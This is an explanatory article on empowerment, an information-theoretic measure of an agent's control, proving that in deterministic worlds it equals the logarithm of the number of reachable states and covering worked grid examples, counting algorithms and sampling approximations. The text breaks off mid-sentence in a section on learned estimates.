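# Empowerment in deterministic environments as the logarithm of the number of reachable states

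## What n-step empowerment measures

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much the actions of an agent (anything that senses and acts) can determine what the agent later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general measure of control that a researcher can compute without first deciding what the agent wants.

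A simple example is an agent on an endless square grid. At each time step it can move one cell left, right, forward or back, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports the cell it occupies. With one action the agent can choose among five cells. With two actions it has 5 × 5 = 25 plans, but they lead to only 13 cells because many plans end in the same place. For example, moving forward then left leads to the same cell as moving left then forward, and moving left then right leads to the same cell as staying still twice. N-step empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of its next n actions can affect where it ends up. The definition still works if the floor is slippery and one plan can end in several cells.

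The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, which on the empty grid is just the agent's position. An *action sequence* is a list of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and n is the *horizon*. The *sensor state* is what the agent registers of the world after its last action. If the sensor is complete, the sensor state is the world state itself. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that fixing the sequence in advance simplifies the calculation considerably, because each sequence then counts as one separate action with no inner structure. With a horizon of two on the grid, the agent makes a single choice among 25 sequences.

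### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The definition rests on three notions from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty of a random variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely directions has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. For a fixed number of values, entropy is largest when all are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of values.

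*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Write H(Y|X) for the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Then

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

Suppose a friend picks one of four directions at random and points. An observer who sees the arm clearly gains 2 − 0 = 2 bits about the choice. An observer so far away that only the arm's axis is visible, left–right or forward–back, gains 1 bit. A third observer sees only the roll of a fair six-sided die, which doesn't depend on where the friend points. The roll has an entropy of about 2.58 bits, all of which remains once the direction is known, so the mutual information is 2.58 − 2.58 = 0. A varied outcome therefore gives mutual information only if it depends on the choice.

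*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities gives:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

A *channel* is a table of the probabilities p(y|x), which give the chance of each output y for each input x. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that, in empowerment, this table stays fixed and only the input probabilities vary. Suppose the observer in the four-directions example confuses forward with back but recognises left and right. If the friend picks all four directions equally often, the observer sees "forward or back" half the time and left and right a quarter of the time each, so the mutual information is 1.5 bits. The friend can do better by picking left and right a third of the time each, and forward and back a sixth of the time each. The observer's three impressions are then equally likely,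 and the mutual information rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. No other choice of input probabilities gives more, so this is the channel's capacity.

Mutual information alone would be a poor measure of influence because it is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. If someone carries an umbrella only on wet days, there is a strong statistical link between umbrellas and wet streets, but carrying the umbrella has no effect on the streets. Capacity avoids this problem provided that the input is free. Klyubin and colleagues remark that it requires complete control over X, which gives it a direction from cause to effect. Their later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) builds this freedom into the model by having a random source, independent of everything else in the system, select the actions. Any statistical link between that source and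 the sensor must then come through the agent's actions.

### The definition

Empowerment treats the agent as a sender whose messages are action sequences and whose receiver is its own sensor. For example, an agent might carry out one of its 25 two-step plans, then try to work out from its sensor alone which plan it was. The more the agent can learn about the plan from the sensor, the more the plan made a difference that the agent can perceive.

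Let r stand for the present state of the world, Aⁿ for the sequence of the next n actions, and Sₙ for the sensor state that follows them. The *n-step empowerment* of the state r is the channel capacity from the action sequence to the sensor state:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid r).$$

Written out in full, the quantity under the maximum is

$$I(A^n; S_n \mid r) = \sum_{a^n,\,s} p(a^n)\,p(s \mid a^n, r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a^n, r)}{\sum_{b^n} p(b^n)\,p(s \mid b^n, r)}.$$

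The fraction compares how likely the sensor state s is after one particular sequence with how likely it is on average over all the sequences the agent might have picked. If every sequence leads to the same distribution of sensor states, each fraction equals 1, each logarithm equals 0, and the agent has no empowerment. An agent cannot send more information than its choice of sequence contains, so with five actions per step its empowerment is at most n log₂ 5 bits, or about 4.64 bits for two steps. Klyubin and colleagues give a lower two-step empowerment on the open grid, log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

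The clause "given the present state" can change the value of empowerment. Suppose a lamp has a single button that switches it between on and off, and an agent can press the button or leave it alone. Given the lamp's present state, the action determines whether it will be on afterwards, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If one instead ignores the present state and treats "on" and "off" as equally likely beforehand, the lamp is on afterwards with probability one half whether or not the agent presses, and the capacity falls to zero. The 2005 papers gave their formula without this condition and deferred the treatment of context, although their grid examples do compute a value for each starting cell. Klyubin and colleagues later worked out the conditional form and showed that taking account of the state never lowers the average value and may raise it. Comparing one position in a maze with another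 requires the version that assigns a number to each state.

The definition is *open-loop*, meaning the agent commits to the whole action sequence before the first step. In work from 2010 and 2011, Philippe Capdepuy formulated a *closed-loop* version, in which later actions can depend on what the agent senses along the way. This can raise empowerment when outcomes are noisy.

Recent papers define empowerment in different ways. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates the open-loop definition, then adopts Capdepuy's closed-loop definition as a more general starting point. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces action sequences with "skills", which are rules for reacting to each state as it comes, and measures the state at a random stopping time instead of after exactly n steps. All these versions measure a capacity from behaviour to later states,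 but they can give different values, so a figure in bits means little without knowing which definition was used.

### Potential influence and exercised influence

The maximum in the definition is taken over probabilities of action sequences. The probabilities that achieve it are used to score the state, and they don't describe how the agent behaves or should behave. A state's empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent actually does there, just as a pipe's capacity doesn't depend on how much water is flowing through it.

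On the grid, an agent that always waits uses only one action sequence, so the mutual information between its actions and its later position is 0 bits. For an agent that picks each of its two moves at random from the five available actions, the mutual information is about 3.54 bits. This is below the maximum because five of the 25 possible action sequences return the agent to its starting cell, while only one leads to each of the four farthest cells straight ahead, behind or to the side. The two-step empowerment of the starting cell is 3.70 bits for both agents, because it depends on what the cell, the body and the sensor make possible, not on what either agent does.

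Klyubin and colleagues describe computing empowerment as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Salge and colleagues add that the maximising probabilities differ from the ones that govern an agent which seeks empowerment. Such an agent compares states by their empowerment and moves towards the higher ones, without having to spread its actions as the maximum would require. The 2005 papers do say that one can interpret the maximising probabilities as the actions an agent should follow, but only if it aims to get as much information as possible into its sensor, and few agents have that aim. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) applies the measure to a person whom a robot is trying to help, and likewise uses the maximising probabilities to score the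 state, not to predict what the person will do.

Ji and colleagues call the capacity *potential empowerment* and the mutual information achieved by a particular way of behaving *effective empowerment*, which Capdepuy had earlier called "actualized". In their example, a hiker on a peak with trails running down on every side has high potential empowerment even while staying there, and exercises it by choosing a trail and setting off down it. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using potential empowerment to rate a state and effective empowerment to rate a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) from a given state.

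The distinction matters in practice because much recent work in reinforcement learning, where programs learn behaviour from reward, optimises the exercised quantity. Ji and colleagues observe that methods for training a program to acquire many distinguishable skills sometimes mention empowerment, but maximise only the mutual information that the skills achieve. A result about one quantity need not hold for the other. Below, "empowerment" always means the potential kind.

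### Where the idea came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a utility function, a rule that determines which situations a system prefers. Designers usually write a new one for each task and adjust it by hand. Living things seem to use something more general, and the researchers' companion paper of 2005, *Empowerment*, explains why they might need to. Evolution works mainly through death, and populations are often small, so a species that could adapt to each danger only by losing members to it would be unlikely to survive. The researchers conjectured that organisms could use a measure that is local, requiring no knowledge of the whole world, and universal, applying to any species.

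The researchers suggested that such a measure should capture the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. In their view, more of each lets its owner do more things. They found a model in the board game Othello, where players had discovered the value of *mobility*, the number of moves open to a player in a given position. Other things being equal, a player should prefer the position with more moves. The researchers summarized their own principle similarly: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

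The idea that evolution favours empowerment in organisms remains a conjecture. In a 2013 review of eight years of work, Salge and colleagues wrote that neither their own chapter nor the rest of the literature gave a conclusive argument for it. The mathematical definition of empowerment, and what it measures, do not depend on whether the conjecture is true.

Othello players measure mobility by counting actions. According to the companion paper, such a count does not work as a general measure of control because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. A measure of control must also specify which results count as the same. Turning a page with the left hand instead of the right leaves the same page open, but the movement feels different. Klyubin and colleagues treat two results as different if the agent can perceive the difference through its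 own sensors. They accept that, under this definition, a person who can make a certain neuron fire but never perceives any effect of it gains no empowerment from that ability, even if a neurosurgeon can see it fire.

Their clearest example is an agent that can perform a hundred different actions, all with the same perceived result. A free choice among a hundred actions contains about 6.64 bits, but the agent's sensor state is the same whatever it does. H(Sₙ) is therefore zero, so the mutual information is zero for every choice of probabilities, and the agent has no control over the world that it can perceive. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states, and can tell them apart, has an empowerment of 1 bit, however few actions it has. In both cases empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, log₂ 1 = 0 and log₂ 2 = 1. The next section proves that in any deterministic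 world, where the present state and an action sequence fix the outcome, n-step empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor states that the agent can reach in exactly n steps.

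## Why empowerment equals the logarithm of a count in a deterministic world

Suppose an agent has finitely many actions, the world has finitely many states, and the present state r is known. Suppose also that each action sequence leads from r to exactly one sensor state, and that this final sensor state is the output of the channel. Then the n-step empowerment of r is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}_n(r)|.$$

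Here $\mathcal{R}_n(r)$ is the *reachable set*, the set of distinct sensor states the agent can be in after exactly n steps, and the vertical bars denote the number of its members. On the open grid, the two-step reachable set has 13 members, which gives the 3.70 bits stated above.

A sensor state belongs to the reachable set if some action sequence leads to it with probability above zero:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(r) = \{\, s : p(s \mid a^n, r) > 0 \text{ for some } a^n \,\}.$$

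In their 2013 derivation, Salge and colleagues write "≥ 0" where the definition needs "> 0". This must be a slip, because no probability is below zero, so the printed condition would include every sensor state. In a 10 × 10 maze, it would give a cell from which the agent can reach five cells in one step an empowerment of log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, instead of log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. Their next sentence describes the set correctly, as the sensor states reachable with the available actions. In a deterministic world all these probabilities are 0 or 1, so "above zero" and "equal to one" select the same states, though they can select different ones when there is noise.

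### The proof

In a deterministic world the action sequence settles the outcome. No uncertainty remains once the sequence is known, and the mutual information reduces to the entropy of the outcome:

$$I(A^n; S_n \mid r) = H(S_n \mid r) - H(S_n \mid A^n, r) = H(S_n \mid r).$$

The mutual information is therefore highest when the final sensor state is hardest to predict for someone who knows where the agent starts but not which action sequence it picked.

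Write K for the number of reachable states and p(s) for the probability of ending in state s. The entropy of the outcome can't exceed log₂ K. To see this, use the fact that the natural logarithm of a number x is never more than x − 1:

$$H(S_n \mid r) - \log_2 K = \sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{K\,p(s)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_s \left(\frac{1}{K} - p(s)\right) \le 0.$$

The sums run over the states with nonzero probability. There are at most K of these, so the terms 1/K add up to at most 1, while the probabilities p(s) add up to exactly 1. The last bracketed sum is therefore zero or less.

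The agent can attain this bound. For each of the K reachable states, it picks one action sequence that leads there and gives that sequence probability 1/K. Each reachable state then occurs with probability 1/K, so the entropy is log₂ K. Since no choice of input probabilities gives more, log₂ K is the channel capacity, which is the empowerment of r.

Salge and colleagues observe that entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, and they tell the reader to choose input probabilities that achieve this. They don't show that such probabilities exist. Ji and colleagues do, by picking one sequence for each state as above. This works because each sequence leads to exactly one state in a deterministic world. If outcomes are noisy, there may be no sequence that leads only to a given state.

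### What the conditions exclude

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, studies agents that see only part of a deterministic world. For empowerment to equal the logarithm of the count in such a world, the known starting state must include everything that fixes the outcome: the physical state, the laws, and any noise that will arise before the horizon. For example, the monsters in a video game may move according to a list of pseudo-random numbers that the program fixed when it started. Each series of button presses leads to one screen for someone who has the list, so the count is valid, but for someone who has only the present screen, the same presses could lead to several. Csaky notes that the general inequalities for mutual information still hold in the second case, but the equality with the count requires the full starting state.

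If the environment has infinitely many states, the count can stop being informative. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) studies simulated machines whose positions and speeds are real numbers, so two action sequences almost never end in exactly the same state. The number of reachable states then equals the number of sequences wherever the agent starts, and every state gets the same empowerment. Empowerment still equals the logarithm of the count, since the agent has finitely many actions, but it no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones. Jung and colleagues avoided this by adding a little random noise to the simulated outcomes, which they interpret as the limited precision of sensors or actions.

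### Why duplicate routes don't count

An agent that can step left or right on a line has four two-step action sequences. Left-left takes it two places to the left, right-right takes it two places to the right, and left-right and right-left both return it to its starting point. The four sequences lead to three end states, so the two-step empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

If the agent picks all four sequences equally often, it ends at the starting place half the time and at each of the other two places a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 1.5 bits. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing sequences. It gives mutual information in its other form, as the uncertainty about the sequence minus the uncertainty that remains after the agent reads its sensor.

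| Probabilities of left-left, left-right, right-left, right-right | Uncertainty about the sequence | Uncertainty left after sensing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.000 bits | 0.500 bits | 1.500 bits |
| 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 | 1.585 bits | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |
| 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 | 1.918 bits | 0.333 bits | 1.585 bits |

An agent back at the start can't tell from its position whether it went left-right or right-left. Choosing at random between those two adds uncertainty about the sequence, but the sensor resolves none of it, so the added amount cancels out of the mutual information. Making all four sequences equally likely lowers the mutual information, because the two duplicates together get half the probability, which makes the middle place too likely and the other two places too rare. The mutual information is highest when the duplicates together get the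 same probability as each of the other sequences.

How they divide that share makes no difference, as the last two rows show. Jung and colleagues describe the maximisation as giving zero probability to actions with the same outcome. That reaches the maximum if one of the duplicates stays in use, but so does any other assignment that makes the three end states equally likely.

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues similarly noted that an agent may treat all action sequences that produce the same distribution of sensor states as one "meta-action". The agent on the line has three meta-actions: go two left, go two right, and end up where it started. In a deterministic world there is one meta-action for each reachable state, so counting either gives the same number. Salge and colleagues describe a practical use of this by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, who in 2011 built long action sequences out of short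 ones. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so the method keeps only a few at each stage. In a deterministic world it keeps at most one for each end state, because a second would add no new reachable states.

### Counting paths

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) derives the same equality from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard procedure for computing a channel's capacity. The algorithm starts with some probability for each action sequence and improves these probabilities in rounds. In a deterministic world, each round divides the probability of every sequence by the total probability of reaching the state where that sequence ends, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Sequences that end in an over-represented state lose probability to the others.

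Suppose all sequences start out equally likely, and let m(a) be the number of sequences that end in the same state as sequence a, counting a itself. After one round of the algorithm, the probability of a is proportional to 1/m(a). All end states are then equally likely, so another round would change nothing. The sum of the weights 1/m(a) over all sequences is the number of reachable states, because the m sequences that end in a given state each contribute 1/m, for a total of 1 per state. Empowerment is the logarithm of this sum.

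On the open grid, with two steps and 25 sequences, the sum works out as follows.

| Where the agent ends | Cells | Sequences per cell | Chance of each cell if all sequences are equally likely | Weight of each sequence | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell | 1 | 5 | 20% | 1/5 | 1 |
| Next to the start | 4 | 2 | 8% | 1/2 | 4 |
| Diagonal from the start | 4 | 2 | 8% | 1/2 | 4 |
| Two cells straight ahead, behind or to the side | 4 | 1 | 4% | 1 | 4 |

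The total weight is 13, the number of cells within reach. Mohamed and Rezende point out that an agent that chooses its sequences uniformly will generally not visit all end states equally often. Choosing sequences in proportion to their weights makes the visits equal, which they see as an efficient way to explore. The exception they name is a world in which every sequence ends in a different state, where uniform choice has the same effect. Uniform choice also has this effect when the same number of sequences leads to each reachable state. If two of four sequences turn a lamp on and the other two turn it off, choosing all four with equal probability gives the full 1 bit.

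When far more action sequences lead to some states than to others, giving every sequence the same probability can miss almost all of the agent's control. Jung and colleagues imagine an agent with a hundred actions, of which 99 have the same effect and the hundredth leads somewhere else. With equally likely actions, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits (Jung and colleagues give roughly 0.05 nats, the unit for natural logarithms). Empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

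A longer horizon can widen the gap. Another example from Jung and colleagues has a trap, a state that the agent can't leave. From a neighbouring state, the agent can either end up in the trap or avoid it, so it has two possible outcomes at every horizon from one step to five. They convert their results from logarithms back into numbers of outcomes. With equally likely action sequences, the number falls from 2 at one step to 1.75, 1.45, 1.26 and finally 1.14 at five steps. These figures fit a state with one safe action and one that leads into the trap, where only one of the 32 five-step sequences avoids it. The maximum stays at 2 throughout because two states remain reachable.

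### How large and how small empowerment can be

Since K is a whole number, empowerment in a deterministic world can only be 0, 1, 1.58, 2, 2.32 bits and so on, the base-2 logarithms of the whole numbers. A value of 1.3 bits could arise only if there were noise or the starting state were not fully known.

Two simple limits follow from the count. The agent can't reach more end states than it has sequences, which gives the limit already mentioned, n log₂ |A| bits for an agent with |A| actions. Nor can it reach more sensor states than there are. Writing |S| for the number of sensor states,

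$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) \le \min\left(n \log_2 |A|,\; \log_2 |S|\right).$$

Both limits also hold in noisy worlds, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. Ji and colleagues use the second limit to show that empowerment is finite when the number of states is finite.

Empowerment reaches the first limit when every sequence ends in a different sensor state. Someone who presses three keys on a typewriter with 26 letter keys can produce 17,576 different texts, which gives 3 × log₂ 26, or about 14.1 bits. On the open grid, most sequences are duplicates, so empowerment falls far below the limit. The agent has almost ten million ten-step sequences, which would give 23.2 bits if each ended in a different cell, but they lead to only 221 cells, which gives 7.79 bits. Empowerment reaches the second limit when the agent can reach every sensor state. In a maze of 100 cells,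 an agent that senses only its own position can have at most 6.64 bits of empowerment, however long the horizon.

Some end state is always reachable, so K is at least 1 and empowerment is never negative. It is zero exactly when K is 1, meaning that every action sequence leads to the same sensor state. Empowerment can be zero even when the world changes a great deal. For example, an agent strapped to a conveyor belt has zero empowerment if the belt carries it ten metres whatever it does.

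### Why feedback adds nothing

In a noisy world, an agent can have higher empowerment if its later actions can depend on what it senses along the way, though Salge and colleagues conjecture that the difference will be small in most scenarios. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, there is no difference, provided the output is still the final sensor state.

An agent that responds to feedback can reach only the same K end states as one that follows fixed action sequences. Suppose the agent chooses each action by a rule based on what it has sensed so far. The known start determines the first action, which determines what the agent senses next, which determines the second action, and so on. Following the rule from this start therefore produces a single action sequence that someone could have written down beforehand. Choosing among rules at random, or tossing coins along the way,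 adds no new end states, so the entropy of the outcome still can't exceed log₂ K.

If the lamp with a single switching button is equally likely to start on or off, an agent that must decide its presses in advance has no control over the lamp's final state. If the agent has two steps and can observe the lamp, it can wait for one step, look, and then press only if the lamp is not in the state it wants. Feedback raises its empowerment from 0 bits to 1 bit.

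### How the statement developed

The equality first appeared as a result about particular grids. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues gave the n-step empowerment on the open grid as log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), and for their maze they took the logarithm of the number of cells reachable in n moves. They explained that this was "because of deterministic actuation and the nature of the sensor", which contains the main idea of the proof, but they didn't give a general derivation. They were already counting sensor states and not just cells, so when the agent could push a box and sense its position, they counted the combinations of the agent's final position and the box's.

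Slides for the 2011 talk *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* show that an agent with m actions has zero empowerment if they all lead to the same state, and log m if they all lead to different ones. The 2013 introduction by Salge and colleagues derives empowerment for any discrete deterministic world, including the cases between these extremes. The mathematics comes from Shannon's theory of communication, where the capacity of a noiseless channel is the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce.

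In October 2026, Ji and colleagues restated the equality as a lemma with a full proof and credited the original result to Salge and colleagues. The lemma holds for the original definition of empowerment but not for Ji and colleagues' own version, in which each skill stops at a random time, which leaves the final state uncertain even in a deterministic world. Any skill can stop before the agent moves, so different skills can end in the same state.

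Csaky's May 2026 preprint has the broadest version. Its lemma replaces the final sensor state with any variable that has finitely many values and whose value the action sequence determines. Empowerment over that variable is the logarithm of the number of values the agent can bring about. On the open grid, for example, two steps can take the agent to any of five columns, so its empowerment over the column is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, compared with 3.70 bits over the exact cell. The preprint is a working draft, and Csaky used a language model to propose theorems and draft proofs, but the proof of this lemma takes only a few lines and follows the steps given above.

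## How to count the reachable states

The equality reduces calculating empowerment to counting. This requires a deterministic model of the world with two functions: `step(w, a)` gives the world state that follows when the agent takes action a in world state w, and `sensor(w)` gives what the agent senses in w. The procedure starts with the present state r and keeps a set of all the world states the agent could be in.

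```
states = {r}
repeat n times:
    next = empty set
    for each w in states:
        for each action a:
            add step(w, a) to next
    states = next

outcomes = empty set
for each w in states:
    add sensor(w) to outcomes
return log2(number of members of outcomes)
```

A set holds each member only once, so a state that the agent can reach in several ways is counted once. After k rounds the set contains exactly the world states reachable in k steps, because every sequence of k + 1 actions is a sequence of k actions followed by one more. The routes can be discarded because, as Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Impoverished Empowerment* (2011), how an agent arrived at a state doesn't affect what it can explore from there.

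An agent in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7, can step left, step right or wait. A step into an end wall leaves it where it is. With a horizon of two actions, it has nine action sequences.

| Starting cell | Cells after one step | Cells after two steps | Count | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
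| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 2.32 bits |

By symmetry, cells 5, 6 and 7 have the same counts as cells 3, 2 and 1. Computing the value of every cell takes less work if each reachable set is built from the sets for fewer steps. For example, the two-step set of cell 2 is the union of the one-step sets of cells 1, 2 and 3, because an agent starting in cell 2 can be in any of those three cells after one step.

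### Why the sensor comes last

Two world states can look the same to an agent but lead to different futures. Suppose a shut door separates two rooms, and an agent in the left room can either press a button that permanently opens the door or try to walk right. Its sensor reports only which room it is in. In two steps, it can press the button and walk through, or press twice and stay, so it has two possible final sensor readings and 1 bit of empowerment.

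After one step the agent is still in the left room whatever it did, but the door may be open or shut. A program that merges states by sensor reading treats these as one state. If it keeps the shut-door version, the agent can't get through with its one remaining action, and the program reports 0 bits. If it keeps the open-door version, it reports the right answer. So the result depends on the order in which the program tries the actions.

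The world state must therefore include everything that can affect later steps, such as the agent's speed or what it is carrying. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) followed this rule in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, which uses a simulated world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. They simulated each action sequence on the full arrangement of blocks but compared only the agent's final locations. In one experiment, lava spreads every fifth turn, so the state must also include the turn number. This doesn't prevent merging, because all the states in the set belong to the same turn.

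### What merging saves

On the open grid with five actions, the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, while the number of reachable cells grows roughly with the square of the horizon. The table shows how many times a program has to call `step`. In the figures for listing all sequences, calls for a beginning that several sequences share are counted only once.

| Steps | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Calls when listing all sequences | Calls with merging |
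|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 3,905 | 425 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 12,207,030 | 3,350 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 841 | about 119 trillion | 26,700 |

The set can never have more members than there are world states, so each round needs at most one call for each pair of world state and action. In a maze of 100 cells with five actions, that is at most 500 calls per round, however long the horizon.

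Mohamed and Rezende say that calculating empowerment exactly takes much more computation, which grows exponentially with the horizon. They are describing the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which assigns a probability to every action sequence and is unnecessary in a deterministic environment. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) computes empowerment for agents with uncertain beliefs about their surroundings. It lists every action sequence, so each extra step multiplies the work by the number of actions.

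Merging saves little when nearly every sequence leads to a new world state. In the extreme case, the world contains a log of everything the agent has done, so no two sequences end in the same state and the set of states grows as fast as the list of sequences. If nothing in the world depends on the log and the agent can't read it, the programmer can leave it out of the model and merging works again. If the agent can read it, every sequence counts as a separate outcome. In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues note that empowerment then has the same value everywhere, the logarithm of the number of sequences.

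Movable objects cause a similar problem in more ordinary worlds. Each one multiplies the number of possible arrangements, and Mohamed and Rezende observe that even a few interacting objects soon make exact computation infeasible. Even if the agent has only a few dozen places to stand, the program has to track every arrangement of objects that could still affect where the agent ends up.

### Common mistakes

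Counting sequences instead of states gives every starting point the same value. In the corridor, all seven cells would get log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which hides the effect of the end walls. A milder form of this mistake is to count one state twice because it has two descriptions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies agents that act through text, where "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position. A program that compares strings treats them as two states, so its count of reachable states would be too high.

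In recent work, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues deliberately measure the agent's influence on the full trajectory, with actions that can respond to events. They show that this influence is never less than the agent's influence on the end state alone. On the open grid, each of the 25 two-step sequences traces a different path, so an agent that senses every step has 4.64 bits of influence over its trajectory, compared with 3.70 bits over its final cell.

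Another mistake is to count states that the agent only passes through, though this often doesn't change the result. Salge and colleagues describe the empowerment of a maze cell as the logarithm of the number of cells at a distance of n *or less*, which is correct for their maze because the agent can use a do-nothing action for any remaining steps. Counting them gives the wrong answer when the environment changes by itself. If the conveyor belt described earlier carries the agent one metre per step, the agent occupies 11 positions over ten steps, including its starting position, and counting them all would give 3.46 bits instead of zero.

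Standard search programs cause the opposite error because they skip any state they have already visited. On the open grid with a horizon of two, such a program would end with only the eight cells that take at least two steps to reach, leaving out the starting cell and its four neighbours.

### Worlds without a wait action

If the agent on the open grid can't wait, it has to move at every step. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each move takes it to a cell of the other colour, so after n steps it can only be on its starting colour if n is even and on the other colour if n is odd. The number of reachable cells is then (n + 1)² instead of 2n² + 2n + 1.

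If the agent is at (x, y), each of the four moves changes both x + y and x − y by one, up or down, and the four moves cover the four combinations. After n steps, each quantity can have any of n + 1 values, independently of the other, so the agent can reach (n + 1)² positions. For ten steps this is 121 cells, or 6.92 bits, compared with 221 cells and 7.79 bits for an agent that can wait. Anthony and colleagues use a grid with four moves and no waiting, and in one of their examples the 64 three-step sequences reach 16 end states, which matches the formula.

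Walls complicate the count because pushing against a wall uses up a step without moving the agent. In one pair of runs by Anthony and colleagues, five of the eight four-step sequences look only three steps long for this reason. If the agent has no wait action, pushing against a wall can serve as one and let it reach cells of the other checkerboard colour.

Without the wait action, an agent starting in cell 1 of the corridor can be in cell 1, 2 or 3 after two steps. From cell 2 it can reach 1, 2 or 4, from cell 3 it can reach 1, 3 or 5, and from cell 4 it can reach 2, 4 or 6. Every cell has three reachable states and an empowerment of 1.58 bits, so the middle cells no longer score higher than those near the walls. If a map is flat where walls ought to matter, it can help to check whether the model includes waiting before looking for a bug in the code.

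### Sampling some of the sequences

Salge and colleagues needed another method for their block world because the agent has 12 actions and looks 15 steps ahead, which gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ action sequences, many of which rearrange the blocks. But their smallest world has only 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 locations. They simulated 1,000 random sequences, counted the different final locations and took the logarithm. In a deterministic world, reaching a location once proves that the agent can reach it reliably.

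This method, *sparse sampling*, can miss reachable states but can't invent any, so with a correct model the result is never too high. If a random sequence ends in state s with probability p(s), then m samples find that state with probability 1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ, and the average number of states found is

$$\sum_s \left[1 - (1 - p(s))^m\right].$$

This formula is exact for independent samples, because averages add up even when the events are related. With one sample, for example, it gives exactly 1. Salge and colleagues treat it as an approximation because one sample can't discover two states at once. They do introduce an approximation later, when they use the logarithm of this average to predict the average estimate of empowerment, which makes the prediction slightly too high.

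The error depends on how evenly the sequences are spread over the outcomes. Salge and colleagues tested several cases with ten reachable states. By their formula, 50 samples find an average of 9.95 states if all ten are equally likely, but only 4.55 if one has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each. Sampling can therefore rank starting states incorrectly. A starting state with five equally likely outcomes would score about 5 and rank above the one with the uneven distribution, although it has half as many outcomes.

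Salge and colleagues see advantages in this bias. When many action sequences lead to a state, the agent can still reach it if one route is blocked. They also found that the randomness helps an agent leave a position where every neighbouring state looks slightly worse.

Sampling is a poor choice where merging works. On the open grid with a horizon of five, 1,000 random sequences take 5,000 calls to `step` and reach about 55 of the 61 cells on average, while merging finds all 61 with 425 calls.

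### Extending a few sequences

Anthony and colleagues' "impoverished" empowerment method builds long action sequences out of short ones. Their program examines all sequences of, say, five steps, groups those with similar outcomes, keeps one from each group, and extends each of these by another five steps. With four actions, three rounds and at most 16 sequences kept after each round, it examines 33,792 sequences instead of the 4¹⁵ (about a billion) in a full 15-step search.

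The count stays exact if the limit allows one sequence per end state, as a limit of 16 did in the example with 16 end states. A limit of 12 dropped the four end states that were easiest to reach. When the program kept only four of 4,096 six-step sequences, each of those four led to a state that no other sequence reached. Random sampling, by contrast, mostly misses such states.

With a tight limit the value is too low, because the program drops reachable states and everything beyond them. A limit of sixteen sequences can't give more than 4 bits. On an open grid without waiting, an agent can reach 16² = 256 cells in 15 steps, which is 8 bits, and the merging procedure finds them all with 4,960 calls to `step`. Anthony and colleagues say they stopped using the value to rate states. They wanted the sequences themselves, which led to far corners and through doorways.

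### Learning an estimate

Mohamed and Rezende replaced enumeration with learning. They trained a neural network to guess, from the starting state and the final state, which action sequence the agent had carried out. Write q for the probability that the network assigns to the correct sequence. Then

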